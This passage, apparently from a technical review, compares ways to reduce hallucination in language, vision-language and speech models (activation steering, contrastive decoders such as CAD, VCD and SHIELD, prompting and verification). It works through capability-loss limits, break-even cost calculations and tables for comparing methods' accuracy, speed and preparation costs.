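The results on TruthfulQA were better. Raj applied the hallucination vectors without further tuning to 150 two-option questions, and the probabilities shifted as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. Only four of the eight aimed to reduce hallucination. In those four, the average probability of the wrong option fell by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1, but rose by 1.8 in Qwen2.5, a change small enough to be due to chance.

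These gains didn't carry over to written answers, where steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. Steering also made some answers run too long, a fault that multiple-choice tests can't detect. With the vector that increases hallucination, five of Llama 3.1's 24 answers were unfinished after 4,096 tokens. With a vector meant to reduce refusals, seven of 24 were unfinished.

Speech recognition provides a more extreme example. Whisper, which transcribes recordings, sometimes writes fluent text when nobody is speaking. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) steered the smaller version of the model and cut the share of non-speech recordings with this fault from 72.6 to 14.1 percent. The error rate rose by less than 3 points on each of three English speech tests, but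 on a Chinese test the share of wrong characters rose from 22.0 to 79.0 percent.

This setting would have passed a 3-point limit based on average English errors. Part of the damage came from an added component that had probably never been trained on Chinese speech. Steering at another layer cut hallucination to 0.9 percent, but the word error rate on the English tests exceeded 100 percent, which is possible because inserted words also count as errors.

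### Applying the same limit to prompts and contrastive decoders

Raj's protocol can be used with any method that has adjustable settings, not just steering. The options should always include leaving the model unmodified.

| Method | Settings to try | Extra care needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Several wordings | Count refusals as wrong on the general benchmarks, and report coverage |
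| Few-shot prompting | Number and choice of examples | Keep the examples in the prompt during every benchmark |
| CAD | α | Use tasks that supply a document |
| VCD | α and the plausibility cut-off | Use questions that need the image |
| DoLa | Layer range | Normalise the scores, and include written answers |
| Declining when unsure | Confidence threshold | Compare at equal coverage |

The team should apply the same loss limit, benchmark questions and confidence rule to every method. It then picks each method's best allowed setting, freezes it and retests it on a shared set of new questions. If CAD reduces hallucination by 6 points and steering by 4 within a 3-point limit, CAD is ahead at that limit. The order may change at a 1-point limit, so results at more than one limit are worth reporting. A method with no allowed setting at a given limit has zero gain there.

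An ordinary benchmark may not really test CAD. Most MMLU questions come with no document, so CAD has nothing to contrast and the model's answers stay the same. Reading-comprehension questions and summaries are better tests. Some of the documents should omit the answer, because CAD may push the model towards a name in the text when it ought to decline or use what it already knows.

For VCD and similar methods, MMStar's 1,500 questions are enough to apply a 3-point limit to the overall score, but not to each category. A category has only 250 questions, so a method that changed more than about 6 percent of the results there would fail even if it corrected as many answers as it broke. A team that cares about one category, such as reading charts, needs more questions of that kind.

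The limit should also cover informativeness. A team could require that object recall or the share of questions answered falls by no more than 3 points, using the same lower confidence bound. A prompt that makes the model decline half its questions would then fail, no matter how few mistakes the model made on the other half.

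## Putting preparation and running costs into one comparison

A team that knows what each method needs, costs and damages still has to weigh work it does once against work that every answer repeats. For N answers, a method's total cost is

T = P + cN

where P is the preparation cost and c is the cost of one answer. Both need the same unit, such as operations, GPU-seconds or dollars. If method A needs more preparation than method B but costs less per answer, the two totals are equal at the break-even volume

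N* = (P_A − P_B) / (c_B − c_A).

Method A uses fewer resources overall than method B only above this volume. If A saves nothing per answer, it never makes up for its extra preparation. For example, Yang and colleagues present CASAL as a way to avoid steering at run time. Steering with a fixed vector already adds almost nothing to the work of producing each answer, so CASAL's training can't be justified by faster answers, only by better ones.

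Preparation includes labels, computation and staff time, so P = wL + C + S, where L is the number of labels and w the price of each. Some of this work recurs whenever the model or the subject changes. Over R rounds of preparation, the total becomes

T = K + RP_r + cN

where K is the work that the team pays for once and P_r is the work that each round repeats. ITI's true-or-false labels, which a team can reuse with a new model, belong in K, while CASAL's labels belong in P_r.

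### A worked example

This example compares a steering vector for hallucination, prepared as Raj did, with a contrastive decoder that needs no preparation. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 7 billion parameters. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 14 billion operations, ignoring the extra work of attention.
- Each calibration item is 150 tokens long and takes one forward pass, or 2.1 × 10¹² operations.
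- Each query has 500 tokens, counting prompt and answer, and contrastive decoding processes all of them twice. This adds 7 × 10¹² operations.
- Steering adds nothing per query, labels and staff time are free, and the two methods reduce hallucination equally.

| Stage | Forward passes | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the vector from 900 pairs | 1,800 | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2% |
| Layer and strength search, 119 runs of 300 items | 35,700 | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ | 46% |
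| Capability checks, 4,418 items at nine strengths | 39,762 | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | 51% |
| Total | 77,262 | 1.62 × 10¹⁷ | |

Dividing 1.62 × 10¹⁷ by 7 × 10¹² gives a break-even volume of roughly 23,000 queries. An estimate of preparation that counted only the vector would leave out 98 percent of the total.

The break-even volume is the 11.6 million tokens of preparation divided by the 500 extra tokens per query. Model size cancels out because the same model does the preparation and answers the queries. A model ten times larger would need ten times the compute for both, so the break-even volume would stay the same.

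The estimate is probably low. HellaSwag, one of the three capability benchmarks, offers four endings per question, and Raj compares the likelihood of each. If each ending required a full pass, the break-even volume would rise to about 35,000 queries. Retesting the chosen setting on new questions, with and without steering, would add about 2,700 queries to the break-even volume, and testing 60 control vectors on 300 questions each would add 5,400.

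### What moves the answer

Each row changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| None | 23,000 |
| Queries of 100 tokens | 116,000 |
| Queries of 2,000 tokens | 5,800 |
| Queries of 10,000 tokens | 1,200 |
| CAD, with a 350-token document in each query | 77,000 |
| HTDC, at 1.107 passes per token | 217,000 |
| A layer and strength search of 16 runs | 14,000 |
| A search that grades written answers | 394,000 |

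Steering compares better when queries are long. CAD and HTDC are harder for it to beat because they add less work. For example, CAD's shorter second prompt adds only 150 tokens to each query.

The 16-run search follows Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They rank layers by how well the two sets of examples separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |difference between the two averages| / √(average of the two variances).

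Computing d′ for each layer needs no extra forward passes, because the software has already recorded the internal states to build the vector. Across three models and five behaviours, searching only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 steered runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97 percent of the best gain.

For hallucination, the same shortcut recovered about 69, 68 and 100 percent of the best gain in the three models, on tests of only 50 questions. All the steering strengths were positive, which the paper defines as pushing a model towards the behaviour, so these figures appear to measure how well steering causes hallucination. A team that wants to reduce hallucination should test whether the shortcut works for that too. The saving is also limited, because the capability checks make up 86 percent of the preparation that remains with a 16-run search.

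The last row replaces multiple-choice scoring with written answers. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used written answers in their search, so a language model had to judge the answers generated in every trial. By searching only the layers where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, they cut the number of trials needed to reach 95 percent of the best result by an average of 39.8 percent. If each search item in the worked example needs a 200-token answer and a 70-billion-parameter judge that reads 500 tokens, the judge accounts for about nine-tenths of the break-even volume. Generating and judging written answers may be unavoidable, because Raj's hallucination vectors shifted multiple-choice answers but didn't improve written ones.

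Labels can cost more than computation. Suppose contrastive decoding adds $0.0005 to each query, about the price of 0.9 seconds on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour. At the same price per operation, all the computation for the steering vector costs about $12, but the vector also needs 1,200 labelled items.

| Price per label | Label cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Free, from an existing data set | $0 | 23,000 |
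| $0.10 | $120 | 263,000 |
| $1 | $1,200 | 2.4 million |
| $10 | $12,000 | 24 million |

Staff time has a similar effect. Two days of work at $50 an hour cost $800, which adds 1.6 million queries.

The model's lifetime determines whether the team reaches these volumes. With free labels, a service that answers 1,000 queries a day breaks even in 23 days, while one that answers 1,000 a month needs almost two years. If the team changes models every six months, it needs about 3,900 queries a month to recover the cost of each round of preparation. With labels at $1 each, breaking even over four models takes 2.5 million queries in total if the labels remain valid, and 9.7 million if every model needs new ones.

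Most methods don't reduce hallucination equally, so a team should also calculate the cost of each error avoided:

(P/N + d) / g

where d is the extra cost per answer and g is the fall in errors per answer. Suppose steering prevents 2 errors per 100 answers and contrastive decoding prevents 5. At 100,000 queries with free labels, steering spends the computation of about 12 ordinary queries on each error it avoids, and contrastive decoding spends 20. Steering is more economical, but it leaves three more errors in every 100 answers. If those errors are harmful, the team may reasonably pay more to avoid them.

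### Why operations don't equal waiting time

A GPU can process calibration items in large batches, handling all the tokens of an item at once, but it generates an answer one token at a time. If it performs ten times as many operations per second during preparation as during generation, the break-even volume falls from 23,000 queries to about 2,300 when measured in GPU time.

Counting passes can also miss part of a method's work. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder for vision-language models that contrasts two predictions, which suggests it would take twice the normal time. It took 2.8 times as long, at 7.34 seconds per caption compared with 2.59 for the unmodified model. Before it answers, SHIELD writes a draft caption, which takes about two seconds, and uses it to find small changes to the image that mislead the model's image encoder.

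Inference overhead makes users wait longer for every answer, while preparation can run overnight without delaying them. A team may therefore choose steering even below the break-even volume, because contrastive decoding would make its service too slow.

### Giving the plain model the same budget

A method that doubles the work per answer should beat an unmodified model that also gets twice the work. In a matched-budget test, the plain model spends its rival's overhead on something else:

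- **A second sample.** The model answers twice, and the system declines if the answers disagree. In the time SHIELD takes to write one caption, the plain model could write almost three, and the system could keep only the objects that at least two of them mention.
- **A verification step.** The model rereads its draft alongside the source and removes claims that the source doesn't support.
- **Retrieved evidence.** In the worked example, the extra 500 tokens leave room for a passage or two. Any search fee counts towards the budget.
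- **A larger model.** Two passes through one model cost about as much as one pass through a model twice its size.

When a method needs a lot of preparation, the methods compared with it should get the same token budget. Spread over 100,000 queries, preparation in the steering example comes to 116 tokens per query, enough to add a few short worked examples to a prompt. Over a million queries, it comes to only 12 tokens per query.

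It is easy to leave out a comparison with a larger model that needs similar compute. *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the predictions of Llama-2-7B-Chat with those of a second 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to hallucinate. Together, the two models use 14 billion parameters per token, slightly more than Llama-2-13B-Chat alone. The paper's main table includes the 13B model only as half of an older contrastive decoder, so it doesn't show whether switching to the 13B model alone would have worked better.

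Other work from 2025 and 2026 holds part of the budget equal across methods. The CASAL paper compares its method with fine-tuning on equal numbers of training examples. Robertson and colleagues give each search 50 trials. In their work on confidence, Yang and colleagues fix the total number of samples for a set of questions and give more to the questions where another attempt is most likely to help. Allocating samples by either the model's stated confidence or a trained probe solved more questions than sharing them equally. However, this test keeps the best of several answers, which requires a way to tell which answer is best. Mathematics often provides a way to do this, but a factual question may need outside evidence.

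None of these three studies compares methods with both preparation and inference held equal. In the November 2026 review, Huang recommends comparing methods at equal coverage or waiting time where the task allows, and reporting calibration separately from deployment.

### Comparing only "training-free" methods

*HTDC* compares its selective decoder with VCD, ICD, DoLa and DAMO, which smooths the changes in a model's hidden states from layer to layer. The paper describes all five methods as training-free and includes no method that requires training.

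The methods under this label were not prepared equally. The researchers tuned HTDC's layers, thresholds and correction weights on validation data. For the other methods, they used the official code or the settings from the original papers. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, VCD's score fell from 29.9 to 7.1 with LLaVA-1.5 but stayed at 69.0 with Qwen3-VL. Unsuitable settings could explain at least part of the drop with LLaVA-1.5.

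Grouping the methods this way also obscures differences in inference overhead. The paper's timing table leaves out DoLa and DAMO, both of which should need only one pass per token. With Qwen3-VL, 3.4 percent of DAMO's captions contained an invented object, compared with 4.4 percent of HTDC's, and the two found almost equal shares of the real objects. HTDC may still be the better choice because DAMO scored much lower on MM-Vet, 56.7 against 70.3, but without timings for DAMO, readers can't weigh that loss against the time it might save.

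Grouping training-free methods together is still useful to a team that can't train anything, since it has to choose among them. The grouping also keeps the model's weights the same across methods, so differences in training can't affect the scores. Adding each method's label budget and time per answer to the comparison would keep both advantages.

### Trained and untrained methods in one table

Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach in an appendix to *SHIELD*, listing the unmodified LLaVA-1.5, seven training-free methods and four trained ones in one table of CHAIR scores. The table marks the trained methods with a tick but has no column for cost. SHIELD scores best, with an invented object in 36.6 percent of captions, followed by a trained model, MCA-LLaVA, with 38.0 percent.

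The difference is only seven captions if both tests used 500 images, as SHIELD's main test did. SHIELD's settings may also have helped it. For three of the settings, the chosen values gave the best scores in the paper's own trials, and those trials include the main result of 36.6. This suggests that the researchers chose the settings using the test images.

MCA-LLaVA takes time to train, while SHIELD adds time to every caption. If MCA-LLaVA generates captions as fast as the unmodified model, it saves 4.75 seconds per caption compared with SHIELD. On the same kind of GPU, it would then take about 760 captions to offset each hour of training, or 76,000 captions for 100 hours. A busy service might generate that many in a week, though a small research project might never reach that number.

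The table by Sheng and colleagues has the same weakness. It lists DoLa beside two methods that fine-tune a second model on HaluEval, a set of 35,000 hallucinated examples. For these two methods, the researchers also tried four selections of training data and reported the best result on each benchmark.

A table that mixes training and decoding methods shows the lowest error rate available, and a reader who needs that may not care which kind of method achieved it. It also prevents a method from appearing best only because trained methods were left out. With columns for labels, training time and time per answer, it would be more useful than a table limited to one group of methods.

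### A table without a combined score

The table below uses one example of each kind of method. "Unknown" means the studies behind the other cells in that column don't give a comparable figure.

| | Few-shot prompting | Steering (ITI) | Contrastive decoding (CAD) | Verification (RARR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault it targets | False output | False output | Unsupported output | Unsupported output |
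| Lowest access | Text | Weights | Full logits | Text |
| Labels | 41 to 82 questions | About 81 questions | None, if α is fixed in advance | None |
| Other preparation | Choosing examples | Probes and a settings search | Almost none | Connecting a search service |
| Work per answer | One pass per token, with a longer prompt | One pass per token | Two passes per token | Searches and further model calls |
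| Measured time | Unknown | About 1.0× for a fixed vector | Unknown for CAD; 1.9 to 2.8× for VCD | Unknown |
| Throughput on a busy server | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Measured gain | TruthfulQA score from 30.5 to 49.5 | TruthfulQA score from 30.5 to 43.5 | NQ-Swap score from 9.6 to 37.7 | Support from sources up 8.0 points |
| Known harm | Unknown | Worse prediction of ordinary text | Copies errors in the document | Changes the intent of 10% of drafts |

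Combining these rows into one score would require weighting each row, for example by deciding how many seconds of waiting a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Two teams could agree on every measurement and still choose different weights.

A team can instead start by dropping any method if another is at least as good on every row and better on at least one. An unknown cell doesn't count for or against a method, so it can keep a method in the comparison until somebody measures the missing value. Few-shot prompting does better than ITI on access, preparation and measured gain, and needs about the same number of labels or fewer. ITI remains mainly because it doesn't lengthen the prompt. If the team measures few-shot prompting with caching and finds almost no slowdown or other harm, it can drop ITI. Whatever the team finds, the result is not a reason to drop CAD or RARR, which target a different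 fault.

The *SHIELD* timings give a simpler case, with every cell filled.

| Method | Captions with an invented object (%) | Time per caption (s) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.8 | 2.59 | 15.69 |
| VCD | 46.8 | 4.89 | 16.52 |
| SHIELD | 36.6 | 7.34 | 18.17 |
| OPERA | 44.6 | 24.01 | 34.88 |

OPERA can be excluded because SHIELD is better on all three measures. The other three methods remain because each improvement in accuracy takes more time and memory. VCD's two-point gain is only ten captions in 500, so the team should confirm it before accepting the extra time.

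Deployment limits then narrow the choice. If captions must arrive within five seconds, SHIELD is too slow, and the team must choose between VCD and the unmodified model. In the larger table, a closed model that returns only text rules out ITI and CAD, and a ban on sending user data to a search service rules out RARR. If two methods for the same fault remain, the team can compare its expected number of queries with their break-even volume.
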